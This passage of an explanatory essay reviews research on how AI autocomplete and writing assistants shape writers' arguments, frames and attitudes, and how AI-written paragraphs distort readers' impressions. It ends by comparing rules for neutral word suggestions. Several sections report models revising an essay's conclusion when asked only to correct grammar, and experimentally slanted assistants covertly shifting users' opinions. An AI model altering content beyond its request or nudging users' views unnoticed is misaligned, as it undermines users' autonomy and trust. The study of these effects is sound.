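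When deciding whether to include a suggestion, the interviewees mostly asked themselves only whether they agreed with it. This is a much lower standard than whether it was the point they most wanted to make. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Most familiar arguments about social media would meet that standard. Two participants said that after several good suggestions they began pressing Tab before reading to the end.

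In the last stage, the writer adapts the text to their own voice but usually keeps its frame. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. This weakened the claim, but the post still described social media as good. The participant then added personal experiences that supported the suggested points. By then the argument sounds like the writer's own, and the writer has some reason to think it is, because they chose to keep it and supplied the evidence.

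Nineteen interviews can't show how common this process is. Three participants found the suggestions a constant intrusion, and some people rejected text because it didn't match their experience. The account also depends on suggestions being long enough to contain an idea and appearing where the writer is looking, so it probably applies less well to a keyboard's suggestion bar.

When a tool supplies a whole paragraph, many people hardly edit it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, none of which was deliberately slanted, then wrote a paragraph from each person's numerical rating, notes or finished text. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, and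 most changes were small. Some of these paragraphs may have needed no editing, since the models worked from the writer's own view.

### The same side for a different reason

One of the 19 interviewees already thought social media was harmful and received negative suggestions. This person said that without the suggestions, "I probably would've given a different reason why its harmful." A judge who scored the post only for stance would not have detected such a change in reasons.

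Changing the reason a writer gives is emphasis framing, because addiction and false news are separate considerations about social media. The reason also affects which remedy seems natural, and Entman counted suggesting remedies among the functions of frames. Advice on limiting screen time fits a post about addiction, while a call for rules on the companies fits a post about false news.

*Reactive Writers* used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. The critical assistant's suggestions were concentrated in a few of them. "Addiction and distraction" accounted for 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the finished posts, and the writers typed about half of that text themselves. People with the positive assistant wrote more than the others about connecting with people around the world and keeping up with friends and family. Each assisted group covered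 a narrower range of topics than the people who wrote alone.

However, these differences may come partly or wholly from a change of stance rather than a change of frame. The researchers slanted the models by stance, and a post that argues against social media has to mention some harm. Suppose every critic of social media writes about addiction, with or without suggestions. An assistant that turned more writers into critics would then lead to more posts about addiction without changing any critic's reasons. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving every writer an assistant that criticises social media, with half getting suggestions about addiction and the rest getting suggestions about false news.

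Suggestions can also set the topic when the writer rejects them. Two interviewees who disagreed with a suggestion said it made them want to argue against it, and one of them wrote about the same topic in a negative light. As a hypothetical example, a writer plans to criticise social media for spreading false news. The assistant suggests that social media keeps distant friends in touch, and the writer types that online contact is a poor substitute for friendship. The log records a rejected suggestion and the post is as critical as planned, but it is now about friendship and might never mention false news.

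Bhat and colleagues compare this with agenda-setting, the long-studied tendency of news coverage to have more influence on which issues people think about than on which side they take. In politics, the effect could matter even if every writer kept their own opinion. If an assistant kept suggesting text about the cost of immigration, both opponents and supporters of immigration might end up writing about cost, and fewer of them about family or safety.

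### Could the influence run from the writer to the model?

In the reanalysis of the 1,291 sessions, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of including that topic in their post (3.65 to 4.23). They had 1.65 times the odds of including it in text they typed themselves (1.50 to 1.82). If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of posts, those ratios correspond to about 50% and 29%.

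The larger figure is partly a result of how posts are counted, because anyone who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction has a post that mentions addiction. The smaller figure seems to be better evidence that suggestions affect what people think of, but it is imperfect because a completion model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Someone who begins "My nephew can't put his phone" will probably see a suggestion about addiction. That person then counts as having seen a suggestion about addiction and typed text about it, although they chose the topic before the suggestion appeared.

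In the 2023 experiment, writers also influenced the model's suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues first tried to slant GPT-3 by placing one hidden instruction before the writer's text, asking why social media is good or bad for society. If a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's continuations did too. To keep the model on its assigned side, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported that side, but only 62% of its endings for sentences the writer had begun did so. If a writer's opinion changes the suggestions this readily, the writer's topic will change them too.

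The 1.65 figure also isn't adjusted for how common each topic is or how long each post is. Mental health comes up often when people discuss social media, so it will appear in many suggestions and many posts even if neither influences the other. I would therefore treat 1.65 as a measure of association that probably overstates the effect of the suggestions. The researchers describe their work as "not strictly causal".

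Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids most of these difficulties. A person's interest in addiction can't have determined which assistant they received, so if people with the critical assistant write more about addiction than people without one, the assistant is the likely cause. One weakness is that Bhat and colleagues removed sessions with faulty records or unusual timing. By my calculation, they dropped about 9% of the people who wrote alone but 17% of each assisted group. If the people they dropped used the suggestions differently from the rest, the groups are no longer quite comparable.

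A randomised experiment has also shown that suggestions can change what people write about when no stance is involved. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) had 200 people introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website, with a writing assistant that suggested ways to finish their sentences. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to favour hobbies, another to favour work and a third to favour hospitality, and assigned the versions at random.

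| Suggestions favoured | Words about hobbies | Words about work | Words about hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote two to three times as much about hobbies or work when the suggestions favoured those topics. The effect was smaller for hospitality, which most people wrote about anyway. These totals include suggested text that people accepted. The differences for hobbies and work remained statistically significant after Poddar and colleagues adjusted for the number of words each person accepted, which suggests that reading the suggestions had some effect apart from accepting them. This adjustment loses some of the benefit of random assignment, since people who accept few words may differ from those who accept many. The two people who sorted the text into topics also knew which assistant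 each participant had used. People introducing themselves have many true and harmless things to mention, so they can change the subject more easily than people making a political argument.

Other evidence suggests that the text people type themselves may change little. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, collected 300 argumentative essays from 38 experienced writers, who wrote some alone and others with one of two language models. Neither model was set up to favour a view. Writers pressed Tab to see five possible continuations, and each one they accepted added roughly 20 words to the essay. In essays written with a model, typically about 40% of the main points came mostly from the model. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, resembled one another more than essays written alone, and the increase came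 from the model's text. Essays written with the untuned GPT-3 showed no such increase. In the parts that people typed, common phrases recurred about as often with either model as without one.

Padmakumar and He measured how much essays resembled one another, so their results don't rule out an effect on the text writers typed themselves. If suggestions moved one writer from arguing about cost to arguing about fairness, and another the opposite way, both would have changed their arguments without the essays becoming more alike. Still, if suggestions strongly influenced what people typed, I would expect a model that keeps offering the same points to make people's own sentences more similar, and they found no sign of that.

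### What about ordinary writing assistants?

An opinionated model is useful in an experiment because the researcher knows which way to expect the text to move, but it doesn't show how far, or in which direction, an ordinary product moves people. In the 2023 experiment, the second hidden instruction also removed the tendency of ordinary assistants to follow the writer. Without that instruction, a person who started by criticising social media would mostly receive more criticism. An ordinary assistant might leave the writer's stance alone and still supply the reasons for it.

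Jakesch and colleagues expect most products to be less opinionated than their model, but they also say the experiment could understate the effect of even a weak slant. Their participants used the assistant once, while people use ordinary products for years, and millions may use the same model.

Current chat models also mostly argue for the side the user requests. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write complete texts, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on 107 issues before the Swedish election of September 2026. The models supported a policy in 83% to 93% of their texts when the request called it a good idea, and opposed it in 97% to 99% when the request called it a bad idea.

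When the request didn't take a side, the models differed. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the issues, while xAI's Grok did so on only nine. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's texts leaned clearly in favour, while the other five models averaged close to neutral. However, the "neutral" requests weren't always neutral. One asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites arguments in favour. Such wording may partly explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, but it doesn't explain the differences between models, since all six received the same requests.

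An assistant that nobody has deliberately slanted may also draw writers away from taking a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an ordinary chatbot that could write whole passages or the entire essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of their text than among people without it.

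But these people chose to use the chatbot heavily. Of the 55 with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and they wrote much like people without it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. To use the random assignment fully, Abdulhai and colleagues would have to compare all 55 with the 45 who had no access.

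Self-selection can't explain another of their results. They gave three chat models essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. While the students made small changes in many directions, the models made larger ones in a shared direction, usually towards supporting the cars. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar. A person who reviews each suggestion while writing could reject such a change, so the result applies more directly to tools that rewrite a finished text.

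### Where and when to show suggestions

*Reactive Writers* proposes that an assistant show text at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, so that it speeds up a sentence the writer has in mind. Suggestions that might change the topic, stance or framing could appear less often and in a sidebar. The assistant could also offer several alternatives and indicate how each would change the surrounding text.

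The researchers didn't test these changes. The first would be hard to carry out, because software can't easily tell whether someone has stopped to find a word or to decide what to argue. After "Social media is harmful because", the writer has taken a stance but not yet given a reason, so a confident suggestion would supply the frame. A cautious designer might delay suggestions after "because".

The essay experiment by Padmakumar and He gives some idea of what offering alternatives would do. Writers saw suggestions only when they asked for them, and each request gave them five to choose from. They still accepted one about 70% of the time, though the researchers had told them to ask at least five times per essay, which may have encouraged them to rely on the model. InstructGPT's five options also resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. Designers who adopt this proposal would need to check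 that the options make different arguments, because five wordings of the same argument would give the writer no choice of frame.

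## Do the attitudes of writers and readers change?

Because writers can accept a suggested argument without believing it, and readers can finish a slanted text unmoved, researchers must ask people directly to find out whether their opinions have changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues did this with 2,582 writers in two experiments, both of which used deliberately slanted suggestions. They published the work in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

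### Essays on testing, fracking and the death penalty

In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour such tests. It suggested continuations of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the Tab key. The third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then filled in a survey that included unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

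On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also moved opinions more than the list did.

Half a point is an eighth of the distance between the ends of the scale. It could mean that half the writers moved by one point, or that one in eight went from firm opposition to firm support. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But the average doesn't show how many people changed sides, since someone who moves from 4 to 5 was already in favour.

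In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. The early survey fixes a weakness of the team's 2023 experiment about social media, in which people reported their earlier opinions only after writing.

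In an example from Science News, a writer typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion supplies a stance and also frames the death penalty as a constitutional matter, where another writer might have raised its cost or the risk of executing an innocent person. The survey measured stance, so the experiments don't show whether opinions would also change if the assistant kept to the writer's side and altered only the frame.

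Few people noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. People tend to find a text balanced when they share its view, so some of those who called the suggestions balanced may simply have agreed with them.

An ordinary phone keyboard should have much less effect on opinions. A 24-word suggestion has room for a claim and a reason, but a keyboard that suggests "estate" gives the writer no reason to think differently about the tax. Nobody has set the keyboard to favour one side of every issue, either. But people use keyboards every day, and the experiments measured opinions only in the short term. The shift might fade within days, as framing effects on readers often do, or build up with repeated use.

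### Why might writing change a writer's mind?

The simplest explanation is that the arguments in the suggestions persuaded the people who read them. The researchers included the list to test this. The assistant had more effect than the list, so they conclude that part of its influence came from leading people to put slanted views into their own writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, said only that the added information did not fully explain the influence. The evidence fits that wording better. People read the list once, before they started, while the suggestions appeared throughout the task and continued whatever the writer had just typed. Either difference could make an argument more persuasive even if the writer never used it.

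Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, but named three possible ones from older psychology: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two things they know about themselves don't fit together. Someone who opposes fracking but has just written in favour of it can reduce the discomfort by deciding that fracking isn't so bad. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat dissonance as depending on D ÷ (D + C), where D stands for everything that clashes with the act and C for everything that justifies it. If D is 4, the ratio is 0.8 when the justification is weak (C = 1) and 0.25 when it is strong (C = 12). A large bribe should therefore change opinions less than a small one.

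To test this, they had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Later, the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Those paid $1 rated them at +1.35. Those paid $20 rated them at −0.05, which was not significantly different from the −0.45 given by students who had told no lie.

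Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the original 71 students, leaving only 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, and three of those seven had refused the job or told the other student the truth. Leaving out students who were not persuaded to lie for a dollar may have inflated the result.

Writers choose whether to accept a suggestion, so those who accept an argument they disagree with have little to justify doing so and should feel considerable dissonance, while those who agree with it should feel none.

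The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as an alternative explanation that doesn't depend on discomfort. He argued that people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, as a stranger would. When he described the spool experiment to people who hadn't taken part, they guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than one paid $20. The students could have inferred their own opinions from their behaviour in the same way. Likewise, someone who rereads their essay and finds three arguments for standardised testing might conclude that they favour it, even though the model supplied two of them.

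In biased scanning, people who write for one side search for points that support it, then remember those points first when they answer a survey about their opinion. In two earlier studies by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith describe, people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with changed their opinions more than people who only heard a speech or read out a prepared one.

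Accepting a suggestion is closer to reading out a prepared speech than to improvising one. If biased scanning is the main cause, the shift in writers' attitudes should depend mostly on what they add themselves. For instance, one person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* accepted suggested points about social media and then supported them with personal experiences.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

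In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper used a placebo to test dissonance theory against self-perception theory. *Self perception theory*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that they told some participants the pill would make them tense. These people did not change their attitudes even when they had freely chosen to take part, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Self-perception theory has trouble explaining this result because it does not assume that people feel any discomfort.

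A much larger test had a less clear result. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Most laboratories asked students to write in favour of higher tuition fees, which few students want. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A control group suggested other university policies that needed attention.

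| Essay | Average change in attitude on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|
| For the unpopular policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | +1.00 |
| For the unpopular policy, without the reminder | +0.97 |
| On other policies | +0.47 |

Writing in support of the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about something else did (*d* = 0.31), so arguing a case can change the writer's opinion without any AI. Whether the students were free to refuse made no difference, although the usual version of dissonance theory treats this freedom as essential.

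Students who argued for the policy also said they felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the control group did, which Vaidis and colleagues count as evidence against self-perception. But among those reminded that they could refuse, students who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. The discomfort may therefore not have caused the change, and the researchers accept that students may have persuaded themselves just by thinking up reasons.

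An experiment with a writing assistant could test the explanations more directly. In their simplest forms, they make different predictions:

| What the researchers do | Dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant suggestions towards the writer's existing view | No shift | Firmer view | Firmer view |
| Give writers something else to blame for any discomfort | Smaller shift | Same shift | Same shift |
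| Show writers which sentences the model wrote | Little difference | Smaller shift | Little difference |
| Ask for arguments on the other side before the survey | Little difference | Little difference | Smaller shift |

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants, straight after they had finished writing, that the assistant was biased. This did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. The result counts slightly against self-perception as an explanation, because people who infer their opinions from an essay should trust it less once they know that a biased tool helped to write it. But the evidence is weak, since most participants in the experiments didn't believe the tool had influenced them.

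Suggested wording can also change attitudes in ways these explanations don't predict. In the hiring experiment by Liu, Lee and Bai, writers rated Jennifer as more competent after the tool suggested phrases such as "analytical". The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* apparently describes the same experiment and adds that people were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. If people simply came to believe the compliments they had written, they should have liked her at least as much as before.

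### The people who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants who had the assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci infers that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. If so, writers can't prevent the effect by declining the suggestions.

Her description is less specific than Dolan's. She said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That would also be true if the 70% who accepted at least one suggestion had moved by 0.7 points and the other 30% had not moved at all, because the average shift would still be about half a point.

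Even a clear difference between the 30% who ignored the assistant and the people who wrote alone would be hard to interpret, because the assistant was assigned at random but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Suppose that people who ignore suggestions mostly have settled views in favour of testing and average 3.4 on the scale, while everyone else averages about 2.8, so that the whole population averages 3.0. If the assistant had no effect on the people who ignored it, they would still score 0.4 points higher on average than the group that wrote alone.

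The comparison could also err in the other direction and hide a real shift if opponents of testing made up most of the 30%, since they have the most reason to refuse arguments for it. Festinger and Carlsmith raised a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Kelman, in which larger rewards had led more people to speak against their own opinion. The people who complied for a small reward were therefore a different selection from those who complied for a large one.

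Asking for opinions in advance, as in the second experiment, solves only part of the problem. People with extreme scores tend to give less extreme ones the next time, whatever happens in between. Students in the control group of Vaidis and colleagues' study moved 0.47 points towards the unpopular policy without writing in its favour. They started at 1.62 on a scale that begins at 1, so they had far more room to move up than down. A writer who strongly opposes the assistant's position, and so rejects all its suggestions, could appear to move towards that position for the same reason.

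Researchers could avoid these difficulties by disabling the Tab key for a random half of the writers, who would see the suggestions but couldn't insert them. The closest comparison so far is with the group that read the list of arguments, because participants were assigned to it at random. Their attitudes changed less than those of the group with the assistant.

### Do warnings protect writers?

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step detectably reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

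The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though. If the 1,097 people were divided equally among four groups, and individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the experiment would often miss a reduction of less than a quarter of a point, about half the shift in the first experiment.

In other settings, warnings and similar information about an AI do have an effect:

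- *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions in a three-round conversation. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.
- *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested information about an AI's accuracy in a decision task, and found that a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on.
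- *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) offered grey-text suggestions of up to ten words from a model that had no instruction to favour a side. People relied on it less when the researchers presented it as having values.

Someone talking with an AI knows that it is arguing with them and can discount what it says. With autocomplete, the argument may already be in the writer's essay, among sentences they typed themselves, before they think about it. A general warning that suggestions may be slanted doesn't identify which ones are, and a writer who finds each suggestion reasonable won't see anything to correct.

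Relying less on an assistant might not prevent a change of opinion. If writers' opinions do shift even when they accept no suggestions, a warning could halve the number of suggestions they accept without reducing that shift.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the slanted suggestion, as the writer reads it. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. That at least gives a writer something to compare the suggestions with, but it wouldn't work with a keyboard that suggests words from the start.

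### How AI help changes a reader's view of the writer

Readers see only the finished text, so they have to guess what the writer believes. Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and two colleagues studied these guesses in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Across three studies, 2,939 British adults wrote about political propositions and 11,091 others judged what they wrote. The AI wrote whole paragraphs, typically of 100 words or more, so the findings are not evidence about next-word suggestions.

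In the main study, 1,501 writers each wrote a paragraph alone, then received one from an unslanted model that they could edit. The 10,017 readers didn't know that AI was involved. The table compares their ratings of the AI paragraphs, including any edits, with their ratings of the paragraphs the same writers wrote alone.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI help, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
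| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |

The researchers also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. The comparison matters because sounding more extreme isn't necessarily a distortion. Someone who feels strongly about immigration may write a timid paragraph, and a bolder one from the AI might represent them better.

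The writers could edit the AI's paragraphs to avoid looking more extreme, but they edited only 23% of them. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, about half the time because they thought it reflected their opinion better. When asked in general terms, however, they disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme, and rated its acceptability at 35 out of 100. They may not have recognised this change in the AI's paragraphs, since it's hard to judge how a stranger will read a paragraph about one's own opinion.

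The AI changed readers' impressions more when it had less to work from. Averaged over 20 scales, the change was 10.5 points when the model received only a numerical rating and 10.2 when it received notes. When it received the writer's full paragraph, the change was 6.0 if the researchers asked it to "improve" the text and 4.8 if they asked it to "rewrite" it. Writers do even more of the writing themselves with next-word suggestions, so these probably change impressions less, though readers can infer a lot about a writer from a single loaded word, such as "death" before "tax".

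### Disclaimers, instructions and reranking

Röttger and colleagues tried three ways of reducing these effects. First, they showed disclaimers to some writers in a new group of 669. These writers saw a pop-up stating, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. The disclaimers had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

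A writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see that a particular sentence overstates their view, so the researchers go a little too far in concluding that writers don't accept these paragraphs out of ignorance.

For the other two methods, 769 writers received AI paragraphs based on their notes. Without any intervention, the paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme, compared with 4.5 points in the main study, where some models had the writer's full text. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the effect from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

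Reranking worked better. In this method, the model writes several versions and a separate program picks one. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two scoring models. One predicts what stance readers will see in a finished paragraph. The other predicts, from the writer's notes, what stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. Both use a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). For each AI version, the program calculates:

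δ = |predicted stance of the AI version − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own version − 50|

δ is positive when the AI version looks more extreme than the writer's own and negative when it looks more moderate. The program multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 when δ is positive and by 0.448 when it is negative, because more writers objected to looking extreme than to looking moderate. It then picks the version with the lowest result.

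Suppose the writer's own paragraph would come across as 70. An AI version at 78 has a δ of 8 and a penalty of about 5.5. A version at 60 has a δ of −10 and a penalty of about 4.5, so the program chooses it even though it is further from 70. The formula also gives no penalty to a version at 30, which argues for the other side, because 30 is exactly as far from 50 as 70 is. A model working from the writer's notes will seldom change sides, but a company that adopted this method would want to rule that out.

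With reranking, AI paragraphs made writers seem 3.4 points more extreme, less than half the figure without it. The method is more reliable on average than for any one person. In testing, the scoring models' predictions differed from readers' actual ratings by an average of 6.2 points for finished paragraphs and 9.3 for notes, which is comparable to the exaggeration the method was meant to correct.

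Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time when reranking selected less extreme versions, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so reranking also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers valued. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant has a reason not to make the assistant's writing less extreme.

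### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether AI help affects what readers do and believe. In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. For each paragraph, they had 20 pence and could pass any part of it to the author, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and could send some back. Readers passed on 1.56 pence more when AI had written the paragraph. In the second, 7,996 people gave their opinions before and after reading. Their opinions shifted 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale after AI paragraphs than after human ones.

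Röttger and colleagues chose half of the paragraph pairs because AI help had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, and half because it had changed them little. Where the change was large, readers passed on 2.49 pence more to writers with AI help, and the AI paragraphs were 2.87 points more persuasive. Where the change was small, the difference in trust was 0.58 pence and persuasiveness did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the effects come from the distortion of readers' impressions rather than from AI help itself.

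However, the pairs with large distortions probably contain many of the weakest human paragraphs, which an AI paragraph could beat easily. In the main study, AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who had seemed unusually unsure of themselves gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6. The AI's text may have been about equally persuasive in both sets of pairs.

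The measure of distortion also covers more than political extremity. It averages changes on 20 scales, and one of the largest changes was in how informative the text seemed. Readers may have changed their attitudes because the AI paragraphs gave them more reasons, which is how an argument ought to work, rather than because the writer sounded surer or more extreme. Researchers could separate these effects by giving readers two versions of a paragraph with the same reasons in the same order, one in measured language and the other in stronger language.

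## What would neutral wording mean?

Suppose 300 people have each typed "The bill would give driving licences to" and are about to mention people living in the United States without legal permission. Without a suggestion, 150 would call them "illegal" immigrants, 90 "undocumented" and 60 "unauthorised" (these numbers are invented). The software can suggest only one word. A company that wants to be neutral could follow at least six different rules for choosing it, and these rules don't all lead to the same word.

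The table shows how many people end up writing each word if, as in the earlier tax examples, one in five writers switch to the suggested word when it differs from their own.

| Rule | Word shown first | "Illegal" | "Undocumented" | "Unauthorised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show rival terms equally often | Each word to 100 people | 140 | 92 | 68 |
| Follow general use | "Illegal" | 180 | 72 | 48 |
| Follow the writer's earlier wording | Each writer's usual word | 150 | 90 | 60 |
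| Treat mirrored cases alike | Any of the three, if consistent | 120 or 180 | 72 or 132 | 48 or 108 |
| Use terms both sides accept | Probably "unauthorised" | 120 | 72 | 108 |
| Offer nothing at contested words | None | 150 | 90 | 60 |

### Arguments for and against each rule

Showing rival terms equally often gives none of them an advantage and saves the company from deciding which is best, but the company still has to decide which terms count as rivals. Two of the three words here avoid "illegal", so two-thirds of the suggestions do too. Adding "unlawful", which is close in meaning to "illegal", would make the split even. The rule also shows a word used by one writer in a thousand as often as a word used by half of them, so a campaign group could coin a term and demand equal treatment for it.

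Suggesting the most common word saves the most typing, because it is the word a writer is most likely to want. The company also doesn't have to make a political judgement about the words. However, "illegal" comes first in this example only because the people who avoid it are divided between two alternatives. Always showing it raises its total from 150 to 180. Showing each word in proportion to its use would prevent this increase, as in the tax example, but the company would still have to choose whose use to count, since newspapers, politicians and people texting their friends use these words at different rates.

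If the software follows each writer's earlier wording, it saves taps without changing what anyone writes. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call a similar approach reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors its user's bias. They warn that it may reinforce the bias by reducing exposure to opposing views. This matters less for a keyboard than for a chatbot, because few people look to a suggestion bar for opposing views.

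A bigger problem is that earlier wording is an unreliable guide to what a writer wants. A lawyer may have typed "illegal" 50 times while quoting the other side's letters. Someone else may have started using "undocumented" after accepting a suggestion, and the software would then count its own influence as that person's preference. New users have no earlier wording, so the company needs another rule for them.

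Treating mirrored cases alike resembles what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, which means that a system responds to the same input in about the same way even when background information, such as where the user lives, differs. For example, a question about where to register to vote should get an equally informative answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. They extend the idea to topics, so a system should express much the same sentiment when asked how it feels about Donald Trump as when asked about Barack Obama.

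In the immigration example, the mirrored sentence might be "The bill would take driving licences from", and the keyboard should suggest the same word first in both. Anyone can check this without deciding which word is right. But a keyboard passes whether it always suggests "illegal" or always suggests "undocumented". The rule can also conflict with accurate prediction, because a person who has typed "deport" is probably more likely to want "illegal" than a person who has typed "protect".

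To find a term that both sides accept, the company would have to survey readers. Suppose it got these invented results:

| Term | Conservatives who accept it | Liberals who accept it | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Illegal" | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| "Undocumented" | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| "Unauthorised" | 65% | 70% | 65% |

Ranking the terms by the lower figure puts "unauthorised" first, although it is the least used. The argument for this rule is that a writer who accepts a suggestion without thinking should not appear to have taken a side. But the rule greatly changes what people write, raising uses of "unauthorised" from 60 to 108. It also lets either side block a term. Activists could get a word removed by declaring it offensive, even if they had used it the year before. And a survey of liberals and conservatives might leave out the immigrants themselves.

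A system that suggests nothing at contested words avoids putting any of the three into someone's text, much as Gmail avoids suggesting gendered pronouns. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe and fair but not useful, and note that refusing only on one side's topics would create a bias.

This rule can fail even when the software treats all the rival words alike. If it removes the three adjectives from the list, the next candidate might be "immigrants". A writer who taps it skips the adjective, and the bill then seems to give licences to immigrants in general. To avoid this, the software would have to recognise that a contested word is likely to come next and show no suggestions.

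The rules conflict partly because they protect different people. Following earlier wording and offering no suggestion are meant to protect writers from influence, while choosing an accepted term protects readers from a slant the writer may not have intended. The writer's interest seems more important in a private message, since the opinion is theirs to express, but the reader has a stronger claim to protection in a letter from a government office.

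### Names for the two sides on abortion

"Unauthorised" is a plausible compromise, but the opposing movements in the abortion debate have no equivalent. Opponents of abortion generally call themselves "pro-life", which supporters of legal abortion dislike because it implies that they are against life. Supporters generally call themselves "pro-choice", which opponents dislike because it leaves out what the choice is. "Abortion rights" presupposes that abortion is a right, and "anti-abortion" defines a movement by what it is against.

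A company that required both sides to accept a term would therefore have none to show, and would have to use the least unpopular one or offer nothing. If it showed terms equally often, it would alternate between "pro-life" and "anti-abortion" for one movement, and between "pro-choice" and "pro-abortion" for the other. If it ranked terms by general use, "pro-life" and "pro-choice" would probably come first. If it followed the writer's earlier wording, any of the four could come first.

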